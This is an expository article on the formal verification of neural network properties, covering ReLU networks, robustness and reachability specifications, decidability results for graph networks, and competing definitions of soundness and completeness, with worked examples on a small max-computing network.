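# Formal Verifiability of Neural Network Safety Properties: Soundness, Completeness and What Verification Can Achieve

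## Neural networks, their specifications and what an algorithm can decide

Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove mathematically, usually with the help of a computer program, that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It grew out of the verification of ordinary software, which dates back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and always produces the factorial of its input. A neural network is also a kind of program that carries out a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple switches. But Turing could check his program against a mathematical definition of the factorial, and nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people train networks for tasks like image recognition because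 they cannot write down what the task entails. They can still write down partial requirements, such as that a slight change in brightness should not change the label of an image, or that a robot's controller should never pick "right" when there is an obstacle to the right.

Programs that try to prove or refute such requirements are called verifiers, and they have competed against each other every year since 2020. Their success depends a good deal on engineering, but a prior question is whether any program, however slow, could return the right verdict for every network and every requirement of a given kind. Such a program exists for some kinds and provably cannot exist for others. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved results of both sorts for networks that take graphs as input. They call a set of requirements *formally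 verifiable* when some program always returns the right verdict for it. Their definition uses ideas from machine learning and the theory of computation.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. One weighted sum together with its ReLU is a unit. A unit is active when its sum, including the bias, is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the output layer often leaves out the ReLU. In matrix notation, a hidden layer with weights A and biases b maps x to ReLU(Ax + b), and the network is the composition of its layers.

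In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) requires all weights and biases to be rational numbers. This matters because an algorithm must receive the network as finite text, and every rational number can be written finitely, while most real numbers cannot. The inputs may be any real numbers.

The running example from here on is a network with two inputs and three hidden units, which computes the larger of its inputs:

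max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The formula is right because its last two terms always add up to x2. They are x2 and 0 if x2 is positive, and 0 and −(−x2) if it is negative. The first term adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger, which makes the total x1, and adds 0 otherwise. On the input (0.2, 0.9) the three hidden units hold 0, 0.9 and 0, and the output is 0.9. On (0.9, 0.1) they hold 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the output is 0.9. The third unit is 0 unless x2 is negative. On (−1, −2) the units hold 1, 0 and 2, and the output is −1.

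*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) calls the maximum function, used in this example, a standard test case for studying the depth of ReLU networks. Maxima of more inputs are building blocks for every function such networks can compute. ReLU networks can compute exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many flat pieces, and *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for all of them.

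Different networks can compute the same function. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) uses the formula with x1 and x2 swapped, which changes the weights but not the outputs. The requirements discussed here concern only the outputs, so both networks meet the same ones, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.

### Specifications and properties

An input specification is a finite description of the inputs that count as valid, and an output specification is a finite description of the valid outputs. The most common form is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, each comparing a weighted sum of variables with a constant. In the running example, the valid inputs are the infinitely many points of the square defined by x1 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1, and the valid outputs are those with y ≤ 1.

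Realistic specifications look much the same but are longer. For example, we might require that the label of a handwritten digit stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. If the image is grey-scale and has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, the input specification has two inequalities per pixel, 1,568 in all. Another well-known example, which Albarghouthi takes from 2017 work by Guy Katz and colleagues, concerns a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The input specification requires the intruder to be at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed to be at least 1145 and the intruder's speed to be at most 60. The output specification requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1500, since an intruder that slow and distant is no cause for alarm.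 Such specifications cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down, and Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is the harder part of the job.

A property is a triple (N, φ, ψ) of a network N, an input specification φ and an output specification ψ. The triple can be read in two ways, so it is not a claim on its own.

- Read as a **robustness property**, it holds if every valid input gives a valid output.
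- Read as a **reachability property**, it holds if at least one valid input gives a valid output.

Here, "robustness" covers any claim about all valid inputs, including the aircraft example and the claim that the max network's output never exceeds 1 on the square. Most of machine learning uses the word more narrowly, to mean that small changes to one particular image don't change its label.

The robustness property (N, φ, ψ) holds exactly when the reachability property (N, φ, ψ̄) fails, where the complement ψ̄ accepts exactly the outputs that ψ rejects. This is because every valid input gives an output in ψ exactly when no valid input gives an output in ψ̄. Sälzer and Lange call this equivalence folklore and note that any algorithm for reachability can therefore decide robustness, by running on the complemented output specification and flipping the answer.

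Negating a robustness property requires taking the complement of its output condition, which is easy to forget. For the max network, the robustness property with y ≤ 1 and the reachability property with y ≤ 1 are both true, so they are not negations of each other. The negation of "the output never exceeds 1" is "some valid input gives y > 1". The inequality must be strict because the input (1, 0) gives exactly 1, so a user who typed y ≥ 1 would get a supposed counterexample to a true property. If no input is valid, every robustness property holds and every reachability property fails, so a mistake in the input specification can make a network look safe.

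Taking the complement of a specification can also change its logical form. "Class 1 has a higher score than class 2 and than class 3" is a conjunction, but its complement, "class 2 or class 3 has a score at least as high as class 1", is a disjunction. A reachability result for one set of output specifications therefore carries over to robustness for the set of their complements, which may be a different set.

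Practical verifiers use the reachability form throughout. Their common query language is VNN-LIB, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a query as whether some input makes all its assertions true. In the yearly contest, a specification describes a counterexample, which is a valid input on which the network breaks the property, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no such input exists (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For the max network, the query would assert the four inequalities of the square together with y > 1, and the property holds if the query is unsatisfiable. For a classifier, a counterexample is an input on which some wrong class wins, so the query needs an "or" over the wrong classes.

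### Why tests do not prove a property

The max network passes any test that anyone cares to run on the square. To see how little this settles, compare it with another of Bollig's examples, which has the same three-unit shape but untidy weights. Its hidden units are ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2), ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) and ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2), and its output is 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 times these, plus 0.07. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. On four points of the square the two networks give:

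| Input (x1, x2) | Max network | Untidy network |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.566 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.967 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.965 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.148 |

After three tests, both networks appear to respect the bound, and the untidy one looks like a slightly noisy maximum. The fourth test, in the last row, is a counterexample that refutes the property for the untidy network. The max network passes all four tests, but this does not prove that it always satisfies the property.

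Test results alone cannot distinguish a network that has the property from one that lacks it, however many tests are run. For any finite set of test points in the square, we can choose another point and add to the maximum function a tent of height 2 over it, so narrow that it is zero at every test point. The sum is still continuous and made of finitely many flat pieces, so by the result about flat pieces some ReLU network computes it. That network matches the max network on every test but outputs at least 2 at the tip of the tent. A proof therefore has to use the weights. For the max network, the proof is short and treats the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1 separately.

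Computers store only finitely many numbers, so one could in principle test every input to a network, but this takes too long in practice. The usual 32-bit format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, so a network with two inputs in that range and three hidden units has about 10^18 possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take 36 years. For an image with 784 pixels, exhaustive testing is infeasible. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test verifies one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible set unexamined.

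### What an algorithm can decide

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. It takes a finite piece of text as input, and in this theory it may use as much time and memory as it needs. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each of infinitely many possible inputs. One example is "Is this whole number prime?" Another is "Does this robustness property hold?", where the input is the triple (N, φ, ψ) written as text. A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops on every input and returns the right answer.

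The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always decided this correctly. Then a program D could take the text of any program P and use H to find out whether P stops when run on its own text. If H returns "yes", D loops forever, and if H returns "no", D stops. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H returned "no" and was wrong. If D loops forever, H returned "yes" and was wrong. So no such H exists.

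The halting problem is, however, semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm returns "yes" exactly when "yes" is right, but may run forever when the answer is "no". If a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this. The complementary problem, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. If a set and its complement are both semi-decidable, an algorithm can decide the set by alternating between steps of the two algorithms until one returns "yes". The halting problem would therefore be decidable if its complement were semi-decidable.

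The search for counterexamples is one-sided in the same way. A simple program could go through all points of the square with rational coordinates, in order of increasing denominator, and compute the network's output exactly at each. If a ReLU network exceeds 1 anywhere on the square, it also does so at some rational point, because the function is continuous, so the program will eventually find a counterexample. For the max network, which never exceeds 1 on the square, the program would run forever.

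A search of this kind can fail in principle, because the only witnesses might be real numbers with no finite notation. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that, for ReLU networks and specifications given as lists of linear inequalities, if some valid input gives a valid output, then there is one whose coordinates have a finite notation. Search therefore semi-decides reachability for these networks. Whether an algorithm can also recognise when no such input exists depends on the kind of network.

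Theorists use reductions to carry such answers from one problem to another. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, the halting problem reduces to the question of whether a program ever prints the word "done". The reduction takes a program and its input, deletes all the program's printing instructions, and adds one at the very end that prints "done". The new program prints "done" exactly when the old one stops. An algorithm for the printing question would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

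A reduction from A to B means that B is at least as hard as A, so if B is decidable then A is too, and if A is undecidable then so is B. Reducing a network problem to the halting problem does not settle whether the network problem is decidable, since decidable problems also reduce to the halting problem. Bollig translates questions about ReLU networks into a decidable logic of linear inequalities, so those questions are decidable too. For networks that read graphs of any size, Sälzer and Lange start from an undecidable puzzle about matching strings of letters and translate it, in steps, into questions about what the networks can output, and so prove these undecidable.

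## The definition of formal verifiability and how to read it

Sälzer and Lange (ICLR 2023) call a set S of properties formally verifiable if a single algorithm A is both complete and sound for every property P in S.

- Complete means that if P holds, A returns "yes" on P.
- Sound means that if A returns "yes" on P, then P holds.

A takes the whole property as text and does not have to explain its answers. S could contain, for example, every robustness property of every ReLU network, with specifications written as lists of linear inequalities.

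### The two clauses

Each clause is trivial to satisfy without the other. An algorithm that always returns "yes" is complete, because it returns "yes" on every property that holds. An algorithm that never returns "yes" is sound, because it can't return "yes" on a property that fails. Real methods also often satisfy only one clause, though less obviously.

The max network meets the requirement that the output never exceed 1 on the square, and the untidy network does not. A program could evaluate a network at a fixed list of points in the square and return "yes" unless some output is above 1. This program is complete, since a network that meets the requirement passes every test. It is not sound, because it returns "yes" on the untidy network if its list contains only the first three test points used earlier.

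Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. It computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the unit's inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses it as its example of an incomplete method. On the square, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first hidden unit of the max network lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. Adding the largest possible values gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation ignores that x1 − x2 can reach 1 only when x2 is 0. A verifier that returns "yes" only if the computed bound is at most 1 never approves a network whose output can exceed 1, since the output cannot exceed the bound, but it also fails to approve the max network, which is safe.

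An algorithm that satisfies both clauses returns "yes" on exactly those properties in S that hold. On a property that fails, it might return "no" or "unknown", or it might never stop. If it returns "unknown", the property must fail, so we can replace that answer with "no". But while it is still running, we cannot know whether it will eventually return "yes".

### Algorithms that never stop

Taken literally, the two clauses require only semi-decidability, meaning that A must confirm every true property in S but may run forever on false ones. However, Sälzer and Lange add a footnote that equates formal verifiability with decidability, so A must also stop on every property in S. Their abstract fits the footnote, describing the algorithm that cannot exist as one that "answers correctly (with yes or no)". An earlier version of the paper, *We Cannot Guarantee Safety* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), posed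 the questions directly as decision problems. Sälzer's later work with other co-authors, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025), likewise describes formal reasoning as using sound and complete procedures to "certify or falsify" safety properties.

A reader who overlooks the footnote will conclude that one of the sets Sälzer and Lange proved unverifiable is verifiable. That set concerns message-passing networks, which take graphs as input. A graph has any finite number of nodes, some of them connected, and each node has a label, which is a short list of real numbers. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' current lists and feeds the sum, along with its own list, into a ReLU network, which outputs the node's new list. After the last layer, a graph classifier adds up the lists of all the nodes and passes the total through a final ReLU network.

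A reachability property of a graph classifier holds if some valid graph gives a valid output. One way to look for such a graph is to go through every possible structure, meaning every way to connect one node, then two nodes, then three, and so on. With n numbered nodes there are n(n + 1)/2 possible connections, including each node's connection to itself, and so 2^(n(n + 1)/2) structures.

Each structure allows infinitely many labellings, but the algorithm can handle them all at once. Fixing the structure also fixes the list of neighbours in each sum, so the whole computation unfolds into an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the labels. For example, suppose two connected nodes carry the numbers a and b, and a layer replaces each node's number with ReLU(own number − sum of neighbours). The nodes then hold ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and their total, |a − b|, is the output of a ReLU network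 with inputs a and b. Sälzer and Lange use this unfolding for classifiers of single nodes, and it works for any fixed structure. Whether suitable labels exist is then a decidable reachability question about this network. If they exist, the algorithm returns "yes" and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next structure.

This algorithm is sound because it returns "yes" only when some structure has suitable labels. It is also complete because any valid graph with a valid output has finitely many nodes, so the search reaches its structure after finitely many steps, each of which ends. The argument needs only that, for a fixed structure, the input specification reduces to linear inequalities on the labels, which is trivially true if every graph counts as valid. Sälzer and Lange's impossibility theorem already covers that case, with output specifications that only require one output to equal a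 given rational number. The two clauses alone would therefore make this set formally verifiable, although the theorem proves that it is not.

If every node in a network computes the constant 1 and the readout returns the total, the output is the number of nodes. Given the property "some graph gives the output 5", the search rejects all 1,098 structures with up to four nodes and returns "yes" at the first structure with five. Given "some graph gives the output 2.5", it runs forever, because no graph has 2.5 nodes. A programmer could add a rule for networks that count nodes, but by the theorem, no algorithm can confirm every true reachability property of graph classifiers and also reject every false one.

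### Flipping the answer

The matching robustness properties are unverifiable with or without the footnote. Sälzer and Lange consider the output specification that some class scores strictly higher than every other class. The robustness property then requires that no graph lead to a tie for the top score, and its negation is the reachability property that some graph leads to one. If a classifier produces a tie, the search can confirm it. The output condition for a tie contains an "or", but the search can try the alternatives one after another.

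Suppose an algorithm B returned "yes" on exactly the classifiers that never produce a tie and ran forever on the others. Then alternating between steps of B and steps of the search would decide whether a classifier can produce a tie, which Sälzer and Lange prove impossible. So B does not exist, even though we let it run forever on classifiers that can produce a tie.

| Properties of graph classifiers | The two clauses alone | With termination |
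|---|---|---|
| Some valid graph gives a valid output (reachability) | verifiable | not verifiable |
| Every valid graph gives a valid output (robustness) | not verifiable | not verifiable |

Lemma 1 in Sälzer and Lange's paper relates the two rows by stating that a set of reachability properties is formally verifiable exactly when the set of robustness properties with the complementary output specifications is. The proof turns an algorithm for one set into an algorithm for the other by flipping its answer. The two rows differ in the column without termination, so the lemma is false there.

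The proof fails because the search may never return an answer to flip. To check that a classifier never produces a tie, the flipped algorithm searches for a graph that produces one and answers "yes" if the search returns "no". When no such graph exists, the search never returns "no", so the flipped algorithm refutes every classifier that produces a tie but never approves one that doesn't.

The same imbalance arises with computer programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide which programs written by an AI assistant may run. If the rule is never to perform a certain action, an algorithm can confirm every violation, but none can confirm every program that complies. He defines soundness and completeness for a pair of lists, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs. The pair is sound if every program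 is on the correct list, and complete if no program is missing from both. If the pair is sound and complete and both lists are semi-decidable, together they decide whether any given program is permitted, so his definition doesn't need a separate requirement that the procedure halt.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a set is semi-decidable exactly when every member has a certificate and nothing outside the set does. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. If a classifier can produce a tie, a graph on which it does so is a certificate. By the argument about B, no such system of certificates exists for classifiers that never produce a tie. Any machine-checkable format for safety proofs that never certifies a bad classifier therefore leaves some good classifiers without a proof.

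### Why the definition applies to sets

The definition requires one algorithm for the whole set. If each property could have its own algorithm, every set would be verifiable, because for any single property either the algorithm that always returns "yes" or the one that always returns "no" is correct. Any finite set is formally verifiable for the same reason. Ten properties have 1,024 possible tables of yes-or-no answers, and the algorithm that looks up its answers in the correct table is sound and complete and always stops.

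This algorithm exists even if nobody can tell which table is correct. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which he describes as an open problem. Yet the set containing only this program is decidable, because either the algorithm that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct.

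"Verifiable" and "unverifiable" give no information about a single network with a single specification. Sälzer and Lange's impossibility theorem covers a set of networks that includes one that counts the nodes of its input graph, and it is easy to prove that this network never outputs 2.5. Conversely, a network from a verifiable set may be too large for any existing program to check. One network paired with infinitely many specifications forms an infinite set, so whether that set is verifiable is again a nontrivial question.

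Even the set of all properties whose text fits on a one-terabyte disk is finite, so it is verifiable by a lookup table, though nobody could ever build that table. An impossibility theorem therefore has to concern networks or specifications with no limit on their size. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about time. If a rule applies only to a program's first T steps, an algorithm can always decide whether the program complies, but any algorithm that is always right must run for essentially T steps on some program.

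Every algorithm gives a wrong answer, or none, on infinitely many members of an unverifiable set. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add a lookup table with the right answers for those members and obtain an algorithm that is right on the whole set, which is impossible. These failures may still be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

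Every subset of a verifiable set is verifiable, since the same algorithm works for it. Every set that contains an unverifiable set is therefore unverifiable, but an unverifiable set may well have verifiable subsets. For example, if the input specifications admit only graphs with at most ten nodes, the search through structures is finite. It may have to check 2^55 structures of ten nodes, about 36 million billion, before it can return "no". If a group of networks all belong to a verifiable set, an algorithm exists for them, but if they belong to an unverifiable set, one may or may not exist.

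### Other uses of "sound" and "complete"

Sälzer and Lange's two clauses are common in the field, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed networks, defines "sound" and "complete" the same way. Other authors use the words somewhat differently. They agree that a sound verifier never proves a false property. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), for example, users can always trust a sound verifier's "yes". But they differ on what else a verifier may return and whether it must stop.

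*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods that certify robustness, allows a method only two answers, "true" and "false", where "false" means "not verified". It calls a method complete if the method returns "false" only when an adversarial example exists, meaning a slightly changed input that gets the wrong label. If a method is incomplete, "false" may mean only that it was too imprecise to find a proof. A method must return "false" whenever an adversarial example exists, so it cannot run forever on a network that has one. In this respect the definition agrees with Sälzer and Lange's footnote.

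Another survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), defines three possible outputs for a verifier: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". It defines a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". Termination is a separate third requirement. It is needed because a program that loops forever on every input never returns a wrong answer or "unknown", so it is sound and complete by the survey's definitions. By Sälzer and Lange's definitions, the same program is sound but not complete, because it never returns "yes" on a true property.

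Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Two other papers also make termination part of completeness. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls a verifier complete if it can give a definite answer to any query, given enough time. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Urban and Miné consider a verifier incomplete if it fails to terminate or reports a correct program as incorrect.

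As a result, authors use different names for the same fault. The table applies when the verifier is used to prove a robustness property.

| What the verifier does | Sälzer and Lange's two clauses | *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* | Boetius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "unknown" on a property that fails | no fault | incomplete | incomplete |
| Runs forever on a property that fails | no fault | not terminating | incomplete |
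| Reports a false counterexample to a property that holds | incomplete | incomplete | unsound |
| Reports a false counterexample to a property that fails on some other input | no fault | no fault | unsound |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also cause confusion. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives", where a positive is a property that the verifier certifies. People who look for bugs usually call a reported bug a positive. Urban and Miné use "false alarm" for a correct program that a tool reports as incorrect. This is a false positive in the bug-finding sense but a false negative in *FAME*'s.

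A method's name also doesn't determine which guarantee it gives. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes DLV, which searches for adversarial inputs layer by layer. The original program is complete, but sound only under an assumption about its search. The survey's own version is sound but not complete.

For ReLU networks with linear inequalities as specifications, any algorithm that decides robustness can in principle be extended to return counterexamples. If the algorithm reports that the property fails, a search through the valid inputs with rational coordinates will eventually find a counterexample. Running the decision algorithm first, and then the search if the property fails, therefore gives a verifier that is complete in the sense of Boetius and colleagues.

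The clause "in a finite amount of time" is easy to violate by accident. Boetius and colleagues' example of a complete verifier applies interval arithmetic and, whenever the bounds are inconclusive, halves the input region and tries each half separately. This is a form of branch and bound. On the max network it easily proves that the output never exceeds 1.1. If we cut the square into 16 horizontal strips, the first hidden unit is at most 1 − c on the strip that starts at height c, and the second is at most c + 1/16, so the output is at most 1.0625.

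The procedure never stops when the required bound is exactly 1. However small the boxes get, some touch the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 is 1. For such a box with height h, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + h, which is more than 1, so the procedure cannot prove the bound. It cannot find a counterexample either, because no input gives an output above 1. It would stop if the network's largest output were above or below the required bound instead of equal to it.

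A verifier can also split on whether a unit is active instead of dividing the input region. *Fast and Complete* warns that such methods are not always complete, even if the verifier considers every possible case and computes sound bounds in each. Earlier work usually assumed that they were complete. The max network is an example of the problem. On the square, only the first hidden unit switches between active and inactive, so there are two cases. When it is inactive, the output is x2, which is at most 1. When it is active, interval arithmetic bounds x1 − x2 and x2 separately, each by 1, and again gives an upper bound of 2, with no units left to split. Adding the two expressions before bounding them gives x1, which is at most 1, so the proof is complete.

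## How to show that a set of properties is verifiable

To show that a set of properties is formally verifiable, we have to describe an algorithm and prove that it always stops with the right answer. The algorithm can be very slow because nobody needs to run it, and simple algorithms are usually the easiest to prove correct. Usually, we either translate the properties into a mathematical theory already proved decidable, which is enough for ReLU networks, or show that infinitely many inputs reduce to finitely many cases and then solve each case. Sälzer and Lange take the second approach in their main positive result on graph networks, using the result for ReLU networks within each case.

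### Turning a ReLU network into linear programs

Interval arithmetic failed to prove that the max network's output is at most 1 because it bounds x1 − x2 and x2 separately. Linear programming avoids this by handling all the constraints together. A linear program is a list of linear inequalities and equations that must all hold, sometimes with a weighted sum to maximise. Algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether it has a solution, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the list.

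A ReLU network becomes a linear program once we fix which units are active. An active unit gives the constraints "sum ≥ 0" and "value = sum", and an inactive unit gives "sum ≤ 0" and "value = 0". If a unit's sum is exactly 0, the input fits both cases, but the unit's value is 0 either way. We then add the input and output specifications as constraints. The solutions are exactly the valid inputs that follow the chosen activation pattern and give a valid output.

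A network with n units has 2^n patterns. The reachability algorithm checks the linear program for each pattern and returns "yes" if any of them has a solution and "no" otherwise. It always stops because there are finitely many patterns. It is sound because any solution contains a valid input with a valid output, and complete because every input follows at least one pattern.

The max network has three units, with sums x1 − x2, x2 and −x2, and therefore eight patterns. To prove that the output y never exceeds 1 on the square, we have to show that "y > 1" is impossible in each. In two of the patterns, the second unit is active and the third is inactive:

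- If the first unit is active, then x1 ≥ x2 and the output is (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1.
- If the first unit is inactive, then x1 ≤ x2 and the output is 0 + x2 = x2.

Both x1 and x2 are at most 1 on the square, so y > 1 is impossible in both patterns. In the other six, the second unit is inactive or the third is active, and either condition forces x2 ≤ 0. The only such points in the square are on its bottom edge, where the output is x1 or 0, so y is at most 1 there too.

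In the first pattern, adding the constraints y > 1, y = x1 and x1 ≤ 1 gives the contradiction 1 < 1. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can add up multiples of them to get such a contradiction. So each pattern the algorithm rules out has a short proof that anyone can check by arithmetic, though there may be exponentially many patterns.

The method works just as well on a network that nobody understands, such as Bollig's untidy one. Its first unit is active on the whole square, and three patterns cover everything:

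| Part of the square | Output | Largest output | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 and 1.13x2 ≤ 0.1x1 | 1.0783x1 − 0.9511x2 + 0.07 | 1.1483 | (1, 0) |
| x1 ≥ x2 and 1.13x2 ≥ 0.1x1 | 0.9943x1 − 0.0019x2 + 0.07 | 1.0641 | (1, 10/113) |
| x2 ≥ x1 | −0.0048x1 + 0.9972x2 + 0.07 | 1.0672 | (0, 1) |

The table proves that this network's output never exceeds 1.15 on the square.

The same algorithm handles a specification that contains an "or" by trying each alternative in turn. Sälzer and Lange extended the argument to every piecewise linear activation function, meaning one whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The algorithm then chooses a piece for each unit. If the function has jumps, describing its pieces requires strict inequalities, which linear programs don't normally allow. Sälzer and Lange add a new variable to the right-hand side of each strict inequality and check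 whether all these variables can be negative at once. The argument also covers convolutional networks, because their layers only compute weighted sums and piecewise linear functions.

Because the algorithm always stops, flipping its answer also decides robustness with the complementary output specifications.

### Translating into a decidable logic

Bollig obtains a more general result by translating networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic whose formulas combine linear inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all". A ReLU unit with sum z and value y becomes the formula "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z", and a layer becomes the conjunction of its units' formulas. To chain two layers, we write "there exist intermediate values such that the first layer produces them and the second layer turns them into the output". The resulting formula is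 true of an input and an output exactly when the network maps that input to that output. Linear real arithmetic is decidable, so any question about ReLU networks that we can write in it is decidable too.

This covers questions that aren't robustness or reachability properties. For example, we can ask whether two networks choose the same class for every input in a region, which would let us replace a large network with a smaller one. We can also ask whether a network can produce every possible output, meaning that for every output there exists an input that produces it.

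Linear real arithmetic is decidable even though its variables range over infinitely many numbers. Bollig's proof writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and uses finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read such strings one symbol at a time. An automaton can read the digits of three numbers side by side and check that the first two add up to the third, since it only has to keep track of a carry. The proof then builds an automaton for the whole formula from its parts:

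- For "or", it merges two automata into one that accepts whatever either of them accepts.
- For "not", it builds an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejects.
- For "there exists x", it erases the digits of x from the old automaton's instructions.

When no variables are left, the formula is true exactly if the final automaton accepts some string. An algorithm can check this by searching the automaton's states.

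A translation proves decidability only if the target theory is decidable, and small changes to a theory can affect whether it is. Bollig notes that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is still decidable, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, but the theory of the whole numbers with these operations is not. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid also require the exponential function, and nobody knows whether the theory of the real numbers is decidable with it added.

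### Why guessing an input is not yet a proof

There seems to be a much quicker argument for ReLU networks. If some valid input gives a valid output, we can guess the input, run the network on it and check the result. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in this way in *Reluplex* (2017) that reachability is in the class NP. A problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in time polynomial in the length of the instance. The length of the certificate must therefore also be at most polynomial in the length of the instance.

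In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out a gap in this argument. The guessed input consists of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the length of the input we need to guess. Without such a bound, the argument doesn't even show that reachability is semi-decidable, let alone in NP.

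When a ReLU network has a witness, it has a short one, but this needs a proof because similar-looking problems can lack short witnesses. If units could also square numbers, for example, a network could compute x², which equals 2 only at √2 and −√2, and neither has a finite decimal expansion. Even whole-number witnesses can be far too long. Take a network with the inputs x0, x1, …, x20 and the outputs x1 − x0², x2 − x1² and so on, up to x20 − x19². If the specifications require x0 to be 2 and every output to be 0, there is only one witness, and its last number, x20, has more than a million binary digits.

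Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument by using a different certificate, the pattern of active and inactive units, which takes one bit per unit. Checking it means constructing and solving the linear program for that pattern, which takes polynomial time. If the linear program has a solution, some valid input gives a valid output. Conversely, if such an input exists, its pattern is a certificate that passes the check. The proof does not depend on the length of the input.

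Sälzer and Lange then derive a bound on the length from the standard theorem that a linear program with rational coefficients has a short optimal solution if it has any optimal solution. The table for the untidy network shows why. The network reaches each of the three largest outputs at a corner of its region, which is a point where several constraints hold as equations. The corner (1, 10/113), for instance, solves the equations x1 = 1 and 1.13x2 = 0.1x1. The solutions of such equations are fractions not much longer than the coefficients.

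Katz and colleagues' certificate therefore works once this bound is in place. Sälzer and Lange wrote that there was no reason to doubt the result, only its proof. They report that the extended version of the paper, published in 2021, still lacks the bound. Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that reachability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The bound also turns the search through rational points into a decision procedure. If we can calculate how long the shortest counterexample could be, we can try every point up to that length and, without finding one, conclude that the property holds. In general, a computable bound on the size of the smallest witness is enough to prove a set of properties verifiable, as long as there are only finitely many candidates within the bound and a program can check each one.

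### From infinitely many graphs to finitely many trees

Graph networks lack this kind of bound, so the search through all graph structures can never return "no". Theorem 2 in Sälzer and Lange's paper on message-passing networks provides a stopping point for one class of properties.

Theorem 2 states that the set of all reachability properties of the following kind is formally verifiable. The properties concern node classifiers, which compute their output from the final vector of one designated node rather than from the sum of all nodes' vectors. The input specification must limit the graph's degree, the largest number of neighbours any node has, and may also put linear inequalities on the labels of all nodes within a given distance of the designated node. The output specification is a list of linear inequalities.

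The proof uses the fact that information travels only one edge per layer, so after k layers the designated node's vector depends only on nodes at most k steps away. For example, a two-layer network gives the same output for a node in a ring of ten nodes as for a node in a ring of a million if the node and the two nearest nodes on each side have the same labels in both rings.

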